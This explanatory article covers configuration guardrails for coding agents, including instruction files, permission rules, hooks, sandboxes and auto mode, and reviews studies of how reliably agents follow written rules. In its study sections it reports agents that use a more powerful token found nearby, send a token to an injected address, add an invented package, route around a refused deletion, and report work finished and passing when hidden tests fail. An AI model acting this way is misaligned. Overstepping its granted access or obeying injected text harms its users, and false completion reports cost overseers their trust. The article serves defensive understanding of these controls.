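# Configuration-based guardrails for coding agents: instruction files, permission rules, hooks and skills

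## What can be configured on a coding agent, and where does each setting act?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop. It reads and edits source files, runs shell commands (the typed commands developers use to build, test and delete things), looks at the output and continues until it completes the task or a person stops it. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex command-line agent to April 2025. Command-line agents from Google, Cursor and GitHub followed between June and September 2025.

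According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code runs in a developer's terminal and can run any command the developer could, including build tools, package managers and system utilities. Developers limit what an agent can do with settings, many of them plain files stored beside the code. An instruction file holds text about the project for the model to read. Permission rules allow an action, block it, or require a person's approval first. Hooks are checks or scripts that run at fixed moments, such as just before a command. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a running command can access.

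The two simple alternatives to such settings, approving every step and skipping approval altogether, both work badly. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer confirms file edits and most shell commands. Even a small bug fix means running the tests, searching the code, editing it and running the tests again, and Anthropic describes tasks that chain dozens of actions. The developer has to be present for all of them, and after approving thirty requests probably reads the next one less closely. Claude Code also has a mode that skips approval, which Anthropic recommends only inside containers or virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage. Developers can restore edited files from Claude Code's snapshots, but the snapshots cannot reverse a bad deployment or a change to a live database.

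A permission mode sets which actions in a session need approval and who must approve them. The reviewer can also be automated instead of human. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start by default in auto mode, where a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Developers who configure nothing are therefore no longer asked to approve each edit and command.

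### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. How the two divide the work explains where each setting acts. The model only produces text, so when a task requires an action, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as the shell tool and the command to run. The harness then either carries out the request or blocks it.

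Each turn of the loop begins with the harness assembling the context: its own instructions, the project's instruction file, the conversation so far, and any files and command output from earlier steps. All of this must fit in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once. As the window fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost. Using the assembled context, the model either gives a final answer or proposes a tool call. The harness allows or refuses the call, perhaps after prompting a person for approval. If the call runs, its result goes into the context and the cycle repeats. A refusal also goes into the context, so it can affect what the model proposes next.

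The agent loop needs very little code. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that the smallest, the research system Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and one tool. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Its self-reported scores on a standard benchmark of programming tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. By their account, most of the additional code in commercial products is for safety, user experience and extensions. This additional code handles approval and blocking, so the same model can be subject to quite different limits in different harnesses.

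### One command on its way through the loop

Suppose a build fails and the model concludes that stale files in a temporary folder caused the failure. It proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Anthropic uses this command to explain hooks.

Instruction files and skills act before the model proposes a command. The instruction file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code) is in the context from the start of the session. If it contains a line such as "clean with the project's own script, never delete folders by hand", the model may well propose the script instead. Skills take up less of the context because the model sees only their short descriptions at the start, and the full text of a skill loads when the model or the user calls on it. A skill about cleaning builds would have affected this command only if it had loaded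 before the proposal.

The pre-call hook runs next. Anthropic's reference places it after the model has filled in the call's inputs and before the harness processes the call. In the example, a filter starts a small script only if the call uses Bash, Claude Code's tool for shell commands, and contains an `rm` command. The script reads the whole command, finds `rm -rf` and returns a denial. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have exited without output. Exiting without output does not approve the call, which continues to the ordinary permission check.

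Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules (which prompt the developer for approval), then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, a general deny rule for `rm` would block an `rm` command even if an allow rule named the exact folder. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode the developer approves or rejects the command, and in auto mode a classifier does.

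Permission rules no longer affect the command once it is running, but a sandbox can still restrict it if the developer has switched it on. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working directory, the folder the agent is working in. The operating system would therefore refuse to delete `/tmp/build` unless the developer had allowed writes to that path. The sandbox would not protect a build folder inside the project, because commands are allowed to write there, even if the deletion is a mistake.

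The hook after the call runs once the tool has finished successfully, so it can't prevent the folder's deletion. It suits follow-up work. Anthropic lists formatting files after an edit as a typical use, and here a hook might log the deletion. The output then enters the context, and the model makes its next proposal.

### Advisory and enforced controls

These controls act at different times, but for safety it matters more whether they depend on the model following them. An advisory control works only if the model follows it, while software applies an enforced control whether or not the model complies.

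Instruction files are advisory. Anthropic describes the content of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends a hook that runs before the tool call to block an action regardless of what the model decides. The text of a skill enters the same context window and is also advisory. Models often follow such text, but nothing in the harness forces them to.

Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, so no wording in a prompt or an instruction file changes what they permit. It also enforces hooks. A hook set to run after a tool call will always run, but it cannot prevent that call. Hooks can run a fixed script or put the question to a language model. If a model decides, Claude Code still enforces the check, but the verdict is the model's judgement and can be wrong. The same is true of the classifier in auto mode. With a sandbox, the operating system, not Claude Code, enforces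 the limits, and it applies them to the command and every program the command starts.

An enforced control can still have gaps. A permission rule for shell commands matches the command's text, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program, because the same program can run in a form the rule does not match. The sandbox restricts the running process, so its limits apply even when a command does more than its name suggests. A deny rule is therefore more reliable than an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and a sandbox is more reliable than a deny rule for controlling file and network access.

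Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides the controls into four layers (instructions, permissions, sandboxing and operating-system isolation), of which only instructions are advisory. He considers confusion between the layers the most common cause of loss of control, a practitioner's judgement that would be hard to test. The confusion is understandable because an instruction such as "Never push to the main branch" and a deny rule against pushing have the same purpose, sit in neighbouring files, and differ in effect only when the model does not follow the instruction.

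### Three sources of harm

An agent can delete the wrong folder for at least three reasons, and the controls do not help equally against all of them.

The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading a path or assuming that a folder holds only generated files when a colleague keeps data there. It is still trying to do what the developer wants, so better information can be enough to prevent the error. A line in the instruction file may prevent the mistake, as may a permission prompt if the developer reads it.

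An agent may have the relevant information and still override a limit to finish its task. For example, the instruction file forbids a deletion, or the harness has just refused it, but the build still fails, so the model looks for another way to get the same result. Adding a second instruction to the file is weak protection against an agent that has already disregarded the first. A permission rule is stronger, but only for the actions it matches.

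Someone may also have misled the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads in order to make it act against its user's wishes. Soldani lists web pages, tool results, comments on proposed code changes and messages from other agents as possible carriers. The attacker's text is then in the same context window as the developer's instructions, and the model may follow either. A deny rule or a sandbox applies the same limits whichever text the model follows.

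The same `rm` command may appear in the log in all three cases. Fixed rules and sandboxes have the advantage of acting on the command, so nobody needs to know why the model issued it. But they are less precise, because they also block the occasional deletion that was right.

### What projects configure in practice

In public repositories, developers mostly write instruction files, although one might expect projects to rely on enforced controls wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

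Galster and colleagues used a language model to narrow 37,249 actively maintained GitHub repositories to 32,564 that showed signs of proper software engineering, then searched these for the configuration files of five products. They distinguished eight mechanisms: instruction files, skills, settings, hooks, stored commands, rules, subagents (helper agents with their own context window) and connections to outside tools. In February 2026, at least one of these mechanisms was present in 2,853 repositories. Of these, 2,586 (90.6%) had an instruction file, 158 had skills and 131 had subagents. The skills were also mostly plain text, with 514 of the 601 having no scripts or other supporting files.

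The same group repeated the exercise on a larger scale a month later. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,738 configured repositories, of which 4,463 had instruction files and only 101 had hooks. Of the 2,525 with files for Claude Code, 415 (16.4%) had a settings file, which is where shared permission rules go, and 95 (3.8%) had hooks.

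These counts understate the use of enforced controls by an unknown amount, because both studies looked only at files in public repositories. When a developer answers a permission prompt with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves many of the resulting rules in a local settings file that developers normally keep out of the repository. Personal settings are also stored outside the repository, as are managed settings, which an organisation installs and its developers cannot override. The default permission prompts need no file at all. However, the configuration that teams share through the repository is overwhelmingly advice.

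The 90.6% is the share with an instruction file among repositories that had some configuration, and those repositories made up about 9% of the engineered projects in the sample. Instruction files are much more common in repositories where agents are demonstrably at work than in engineered projects overall. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories to which coding agents had submitted changes, and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. The most common format was AGENTS.md, a convention that several products share.

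### Equivalents in other products

Other coding agents have close counterparts to Claude Code's mechanisms. The table lists their locations in a repository, as Galster and colleagues recorded them from the vendors' documentation in February 2026, and marks later changes.

| Mechanism | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | `CLAUDE.md`; later also `AGENTS.md` | `AGENTS.md` | `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md` and others | `AGENTS.md` | `GEMINI.md` |
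| Settings | `.claude/settings.json` | `.codex/config.toml` | on the GitHub website | `.cursor/cli.json` | `.gemini/settings.json` |
| Skills | `.claude/skills/` | `.codex/skills/` | `.github/skills/` | `.cursor/skills/` | `.gemini/skills/` |
| Hooks | in the settings file | none in February; present by July 2026 | `.github/hooks/` | `.cursor/hooks.json` | in the settings file |

Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's hooks copy the vocabulary of Claude Code's word for word. They also found that Codex and Gemini CLI have built-in sandboxes for three operating systems, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is optional. In June 2026, Google replaced Gemini CLI with the closed-source Antigravity CLI for consumers but kept Gemini CLI available to enterprise customers.

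The files in `.cursor/rules/` and in Claude Code's `.claude/rules/` contain advisory instructions for the model. Despite the shared name, they are unrelated to permission rules.

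## How reliably do agents follow an instruction file?

Most of the configuration that teams share is advice in an instruction file, so how well it works depends largely on how often agents follow it. Researchers began to measure this directly only in 2026. Earlier work mostly described what the files contain, or compared how many tasks agents completed with and without an instruction file.

### How the file reaches the model

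An agent may fail to follow an instruction because the instruction never entered its context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in four places. An organisation can install one for all users of a machine. A developer can keep personal instructions for all projects in the home directory. The team's file sits in the repository, and a developer can add private notes about that project in `CLAUDE.local.md`. Claude Code loads these files in that order, from the broadest scope to the narrowest.

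Claude Code also loads the `CLAUDE.md` files in every directory above the one where the session starts. A session started in `shop/payments/` loads `shop/CLAUDE.md` first, then `shop/payments/CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code joins these files into one text, so if they disagree, the model receives both instructions, and Anthropic warns that it may pick one arbitrarily. By contrast, the software settles conflicts between permission rules in a fixed order.

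Instruction files in directories below the starting point load only when the agent reads a file in the same directory. Files in `.claude/rules/` that a developer has tied to certain paths also load when the agent reads a matching file, not at every tool call. This can matter for safety. If a team keeps its warning about production databases in `migrations/CLAUDE.md`, an agent that runs the migration command without first reading a file in that folder won't have seen the warning.

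An instruction file can import other files with a line such as `@docs/git-instructions.md`, and imported files can import more, up to four levels deep. All of them load at the start, so splitting a long file this way keeps it organized but doesn't save any context. The first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the developer for approval, to protect against files that other people have committed. If the developer declines, the imports stay off and Claude Code does not ask again.

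The harness delivers all this text as a user message after the system prompt, which holds the harness's own standing instructions. Anthropic writes that Claude tries to follow the text but that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflicting.

When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to free up space, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back in the context. Nested files and path-specific rules return only when the agent next reads a file they apply to. An instruction that the developer only typed into the conversation may be lost, so a rule that has to last through a long session belongs in the main file.

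Claude Code also keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. The agent records the user's preferences and corrections, decisions about the project, and pointers to outside information. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to these notes load at the start of every session, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The feature is on by default. If a developer tells the agent to remember a rule, Claude Code saves it in these notes rather than in CLAUDE.md. The notes stay on one machine, so colleagues' agents will not have the rule. The notes are advisory too, and anyone who can edit them can change what the agent reads.

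A developer can check what has loaded with the `/context` command. That is worth doing before concluding that the model ignored a rule.

### What developers write in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest description of instruction files. It covers 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. The median file had 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 335 for Codex. Two of the researchers read a sample of 332 files and sorted the content into 16 categories.

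| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as use of version control | 65.1% |
| Building and running | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

The security figure is low, and it probably overstates how many files set limits on the agent. The category covers the security of the software under development, and the study's printed example describes a product's own access controls. A line such as "never push to the main branch" would probably fall under development process instead. The study therefore does not count the files that contain prohibitions, but it shows that most of the text is working knowledge, such as how to run the tests, where things are, and how the team writes code.

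Developers add much more to these files than they remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 67% of the Claude Code files had changed in more than one commit, with a median of 57 words added and fewer than 15 deleted per change. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 deleted any. Outdated instructions can therefore accumulate, and the model has no sure way to distinguish them from current ones.

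The same researchers found some evidence that the text of an instruction file affects the code. They compared the lines agents wrote before and after two repositories added a four-space indentation rule partway through development. In one, which used Claude Code, the share of lines breaking the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0%. In the other, which used Copilot, it fell from 20.2% to 7.6%. These drops are large, but two hand-picked projects without a comparison group cannot prove that the rule caused them, and the first project had only 342 lines from before the rule. Agents in that project also wrote 939 lines that broke the rule after it was added, even though it was very clear.

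### One simple rule in 1,650 sessions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with Claude Code. The instruction file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The comment has no other use, so an agent would never add it by chance. The rule is also impossible to misunderstand, and a program can check whether each function follows it. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. Most of the sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one small web project, with five programming tasks.

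The instruction file clearly caused the agents to add the comment, but not reliably. Without the file, they added it to none of 1,669 functions. With it, compliance on the main project was around 60 to 68%.

McMillan then varied the file itself, and very little happened:

| What varied | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, from top to bottom in five steps | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
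| One file, two files, or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, there was positive evidence of no effect, with the data favouring "no effect" over "some effect" by about ten to one for length and nearly twenty to one for contradiction. For position and number of files, the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

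McMillan's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files under 200 lines, which Anthropic gives because longer files reduce adherence. Both could be right. McMillan tested a single rule in files of up to 500 lines, and length may matter more in longer files or when the agent has to follow many rules at once. But the experiment provides no evidence that shortening a 400-line file will make an agent follow it better.

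The task made a much bigger difference to compliance. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent wrote a button component and 82.6% for a small status page, each of which took about one function. It was 72.7% for adding a login system and 71.3% for building a dashboard, each of which took 15 or 16 functions. It dropped to 45.1% for reworking an existing sidebar, the only task that mainly changed existing code. That task also differed from the others in several other ways, so the experiment can't establish that editing code is harder than writing it. Compliance also fell to 54.9% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.6 on the original project, and to 56.7% on a larger project with the same instruction file, so a compliance rate measured in one project is a poor guide to compliance in another.

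The largest effect in the data, which McMillan had not set out to look for, was a decline in compliance over a session. The odds of compliance (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance) were about 5.6% lower for each function than for the one before. An agent that starts with a 67% chance of complying has odds of two to one. Ten functions later, at that average rate, the odds would be about 1.1 to one, or a 53% chance.

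That average combines tasks with quite different patterns. In the dashboard task, the odds of compliance fell steeply, by about 17% with each function. In the login task, compliance dipped early and then recovered, so there was no overall trend. Much of the drop came early. In about two thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, the agent left out the comment at least once, and in half of those it had done so by the fourth function. After the first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions. Gradual forgetting seems to explain only part of this. In some sessions the agent may never have properly adopted the rule, and McMillan could not separate the two explanations. The finding came from exploratory analysis, so it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

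An agent that acknowledges a rule can still break it. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, it left out the comment in 28% of the functions it wrote, compared with 37% in other sessions.

These rates may not carry over to rules that matter for safety. The marker rule requires an extra action at every function, so the agent has many chances to omit it, whereas a prohibition such as "never delete the data folder" matters only once the agent has some reason to delete the folder. Agents may well follow prohibitions more often, particularly those that agree with a model's general training, but they may follow them less often when breaking the rule would finish the task. The marker rule tests neither possibility. The tests also used sessions with a single prompt, so they cannot show how reliably agents follow rules in a long conversation that the harness has condensed.

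### Rules from real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether code that agents committed to 268 public repositories followed the developers' written instructions. They matched each of 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex to the version of the instruction file in force at the time, using 621 versions in total.

To check thousands of different rules, the researchers used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from the files and keep the 6,552 that were explicit, described a concrete action and left visible evidence in the code. For each of these, another model wrote ten small checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits. Each pair had one commit that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with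 it. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Small samples explain only part of this split. Half of the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and about a quarter had just one, where the result can only be 0 or 100%. But if agents had a 60% chance of following any instruction at each of three commits, they would follow about 72% of instructions at some commits and not at others. Voria and colleagues found this mixed record for 12.7% of instructions with at least three applicable commits. It seems that agents tend to either follow a given rule consistently or ignore it, at least within one project. A team can therefore learn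 something useful by checking each of its rules once or twice, but checking a few rules thoroughly would reveal little about the others.

The checking scripts are the weak point of the study. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If an instruction said to name test files after the module, as in `test_parser.py`, a faulty script might require a file with exactly that name and fail every commit without one. That instruction would then be counted among the 37.3% that agents supposedly never followed. Scripts could also overstate compliance, because 62.3% of the accepted ones reported success when they found nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out commits that touched no relevant type of file, but some of these empty successes probably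 remained, and the instructions involved could be counted among those that agents always followed.

Both extremes are therefore probably too large, by unknown amounts. The scripts also checked whole files, so they could attribute existing violations to the agent, and the researchers could not tell whether an agent would have done the same thing without the instruction. For example, a project that asks for the usual naming style of its programming language will see high compliance whether or not the file affects the model's output. The 59.8% figure does not confirm the similar average in the marker experiment, because the two numbers measure different things.

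The rules that matter most for safety are largely missing from the results. Instructions such as "run the linter before committing" and "ask before deleting anything" are clear and concrete, but the finished code does not show whether the agent followed them. Instructions about building and running made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable ones, but only 2.9% of those with visible evidence. Only 18 security instructions reached the final comparison. Among the categories with enough data, agents followed testing instructions less often (49.2%) than those on implementation details (63.6%). Voria and colleagues also found higher compliance for Copilot (66.0%) than for Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%), but the projects behind these figures had different instructions, so the figures cannot be used to rank the agents.

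An earlier study by Yang and colleagues came closer to testing rules with consequences. According to Voria and colleagues, it used a controlled set of 106 issues to test whether four agents respected repositories' policies on AI contributions. These policies included outright bans, duties to disclose the use of AI, and checks that a contributor must complete first. Voria and colleagues cite the study as a sign that agents do fail to comply with documented rules. Such a policy is also weaker if it is in a document that the harness does not load, because the agent then has to find it.

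### A rules file at a boundary

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested instruction files in situations where an agent could do something clearly forbidden. It ran four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) in a closed container with permission prompts switched off. Each agent had no instruction file, a one-page file of rules, or a neutral file of the same length with no checkable rules.

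Three of the agents also faced four kinds of temptation to cross a boundary, and in each test the rules file included one extra rule about that boundary. In one kind, a service refused a request while the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". In another, a job's access token had expired while a more powerful one was in a nearby file. In the third, text that the agent read contained an instruction to send its token to an extra address on the imitation service, which the task did not require. In the fourth, a project file recommended an invented software package for a job that needed none.

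For the first three temptations, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and the imitation service, a filter that used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no language model. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were runs of OpenCode, and the gate blocked every attempt. In the runs with the neutral file and no gate, a forbidden request reached the service in seven of 45, and the service itself refused it in three of those seven.

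These numbers don't cleanly compare the gate with the rules file. The plan was to run the rules file both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, the runs with the rules file and those with no file all took place behind the gate. It is therefore unknown how often a forbidden request would have got through with the rules file alone. The sample is also too small for the difference between three attempts and two to mean anything. The gate did stop every forbidden request, whatever the agent had read, and one agent made such a request in two runs despite having a rule against it in its context. Dhuri adds that the gate worked because it was possible to list the forbidden requests in advance, which a team cannot always do.

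There is one hint that the instruction file helped. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the more powerful token it had found. With the file, which forbade using credentials not given for the task, it tried to use such a token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. This was one of many secondary measurements, and five runs are very few. If the file does make this behaviour rarer, it is worth having, but it cannot be the final safeguard.

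### When following the file causes the failure

The clearest effect of the rules file in this study was to lower Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

Two of the rules conflicted, which Dhuri had not intended. One required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. The other required it to make requests such as payments safe to send twice, by requiring a unique key with each request so that the software could recognise a duplicate. Codex CLI added this key requirement to routes where the task had not mentioned it. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the new code rejected their requests. A third rule required the agent to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement, which makes Codex CLI's choice defensible.

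Codex CLI arguably gave the file more weight than the other three agents did, and the hidden tests reflect the author's view of which rule should take precedence, so it is hard to call this disobedience. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI ended by reporting that the work was finished and its tests had passed. The tests it had written did pass, but the code failed most of the hidden tests. A developer reading the closing message would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

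The marker experiment found no harm from a contradicting instruction, but McMillan checked only whether the agent still added the comment. Dhuri checked whether the resulting program worked. The two results are compatible because a conflict between rules can break the program without affecting compliance with one of them.

The study has serious limits beyond the script error. Each combination of agent, project and file ran only once, and the 11 misleading reports come from just four projects, where the first mistake carried over into later steps. One person wrote the rules, projects and tests and scored the results. Codex CLI ran a default model instead of the one named in the plan. Three further conditions never ran: a file written by an agent, rules repeated at every step, and a file containing an outdated rule. The drop to 67.7% is best read as an example of what can happen rather than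 an estimate of how often it happens.

Instruction files seem to have little effect on ordinary task success. According to Voria and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues found slightly lower success with model-written files, slightly higher success with developer-written files, and about 20% higher cost. They also found that agents used tools named in the file far more often than other tools, so the text does influence what agents do.

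### Repeated chances

A compliance rate describes one occasion, but a working agent encounters the same rule many times. If it follows the rule with probability p each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it follows the rule all n times is pⁿ. At 99% compliance, which is far above any average in these studies, the chance of 100 occasions without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

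| Rule kept each time | 10 occasions | 100 occasions | 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The occasions are not really independent. Results from real projects suggest that an agent often keeps a rule every time or breaks it every time. If the agent always keeps a certain rule in 99 of 100 projects and never keeps it in the other, average compliance is again 99%, but 99 of the projects will never have a violation. The formula overestimates the risk of a violation for those projects and greatly underestimates it for the last one. A team does not know in advance which kind of project it has.

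How reliably an agent must follow a rule also depends on how often the rule applies and how much harm one violation can do. A rule about code style applies to almost every edit, so violations will be frequent, but a reviewer or an automatic check can find and correct them. A rule against deleting a live database may apply only a few times a year, but even one violation can be unacceptable. An instruction file suits the style rule well, but for the deletion rule the team would want reliability close to the bottom row of the table, and it has no way of knowing whether the file provides that.

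### Do newer models follow instructions more often?

The marker experiment provides some evidence that these rates will improve as models do. Claude Opus 4.7 added the comment to 82.0% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Opus 4.6 with the same file. Opus 4.7 did almost as well (81.2%) when McMillan put the rule in the middle of the file and added a contradicting instruction.

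However, the comparison is not fair. Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code, which turns on an extended reasoning mode by default, so the improvement could come from the model, the program or the reasoning mode. The 82% also excludes 18 of Opus 4.7's 100 runs with an instruction file, in which it asked a clarifying question instead of writing code. Nearly all the runs that produced no code, with or without an instruction file, were on the login and sidebar tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 had its lowest compliance on the sidebar task. Excluding difficult runs would raise the average even if the model were no better at following rules. A more capable model does not necessarily comply more often, since Opus 4.6 was the more capable of the earlier pair and complied less.

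The boundary tests used more recent models and support the reply better. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted no forbidden request in 60 runs behind the gate. Half of those runs had no rules file, so this result was due at least partly to the models. Codex CLI crossed a boundary in two of the runs without a gate, once by sending its token to the planted address and once by adding the invented package.

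Sixty clean runs are encouraging, but they are too few to show that the failure rate is very low. An agent that attempted something forbidden in 5% of such situations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 60 of them without an attempt. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 occasions, a tester would need about 30,000 independent occasions without a violation. That is nearly twice the number of functions in the whole marker experiment, and the tester would have to repeat the test for each new model.

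## Which written rules can a permission rule enforce?

A developer who cannot rely on the model to follow a rule every time can have the software enforce it. In Claude Code, the simplest way is a permission rule, which needs no programming. However, a permission rule is only a pattern that Claude Code compares with each proposed tool call, and most of the security rules developers write in CLAUDE.md cannot be written as such patterns.

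### What a permission rule can match

A permission rule consists of a tool's name and, usually, a pattern in parentheses. The developer puts it in one of three lists, for calls that Claude Code should allow, ask about or deny. For example, `Bash(npm test)` in the allow list lets the agent run a JavaScript project's tests without approval. `Bash(git push *)` in the ask list brings up a prompt before any command that begins with `git push`, because the asterisk stands for any text. Anthropic documents four main things that a rule can name:

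| What the rule names | Example | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | deny `WebFetch` | The model no longer sees the tool for fetching web pages | Other tools may be able to do the same job |
| Command | deny `Bash(rm *)` | Blocks `rm` with any arguments | Covers the text of the command, not everything that can delete files |
| Path | deny `Read(./.env)` | Keeps the file tools, and familiar commands such as `cat`, away from a file that often holds passwords | Does not cover a script that opens the file itself |
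| Domain | allow `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Lets the fetching tool load pages from that host | Does not cover subdomains, or restrict downloads through the shell |

Small details of a rule can change what it protects. If a developer's personal settings deny `Read(/secrets/**)`, the rule protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory, not the project's `secrets` folder, because a single leading slash makes the path relative to the location of the settings. Claude Code also accepts `Write(docs/**)` but never matches it against an edit, so the developer has to write `Edit(docs/**)` instead. Both rules look right, so it is worth testing a new deny rule on a harmless file.

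### Commands with several parts

Agents often join shell commands on one line, as in `cd /tmp && git clean -f`, which changes to a folder and then deletes files that Git does not track. Claude Code splits the line and checks each part, so a rule for `git clean` still matches. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, but the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed or is a recognised read-only command. Similarly, if a file path is a link to another path, an allow rule must match both, but a deny rule applies if it matches either. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only and asks for approval.

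OpenCode, one of the open-source harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues compared, also parses shell commands. In early 2026, it turned each line into a syntax tree, which shows the programs the line calls and their arguments, and compared each command in the tree with the developer's patterns. For common file commands such as `rm` and `cp`, it also worked out which paths the arguments referred to and by default asked before touching anything outside the project. Barbaste and colleagues list this kind of "syntax-aware command permissioning" among 29 recurring design patterns. Parsing a line does not show what the programs it starts will do.

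### Which rule wins

OpenCode and Claude Code settle conflicts between rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, so a broad denial can't have exceptions but is hard to weaken by accident. In OpenCode, the last matching rule applies, so a developer can deny a whole family of commands and add an exception below. According to Docker's *Permissions*, its agent software checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask.

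Suppose a developer has an ask rule for all pushes and an allow rule for pushes to a test branch. Claude Code would prompt before a push to the test branch, Docker's agent would run it, and OpenCode would apply whichever rule came last. A team that copies its rules from one product to another may therefore get different protection.

In Claude Code, a deny rule in any settings file also overrides an allow rule in any other. The exception is a mod, an add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic, if the machine has no managed settings and the developer has not signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

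### What the permission mode changes

If no rule matches a call, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Anthropic describes six:

| Mode | What happens when no rule matches |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person approves most edits, shell commands and network access. Reading project files and running read-only commands need no approval. |
| Accept edits | Edits in the working directory run without a prompt, as do common file commands there, including `rm`. |
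| Plan | The agent explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit until the developer approves it. |
| Auto | Most file reads and edits in the working directory run. A classifier reviews most other actions. |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies every call that would otherwise prompt. |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without a prompt. |

Deny rules block in every mode. Ask rules also override the mode, so they still prompt when a developer has otherwise bypassed permissions. In accept-edits mode, an agent could delete a build folder inside the project without asking, but a deny rule for `rm` would stop it. Claude Code also has some built-in protection. For example, no allow rule can approve an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as targeting the home directory or file system root, although Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands.

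Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for individual and Team plans from 14 August, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor.

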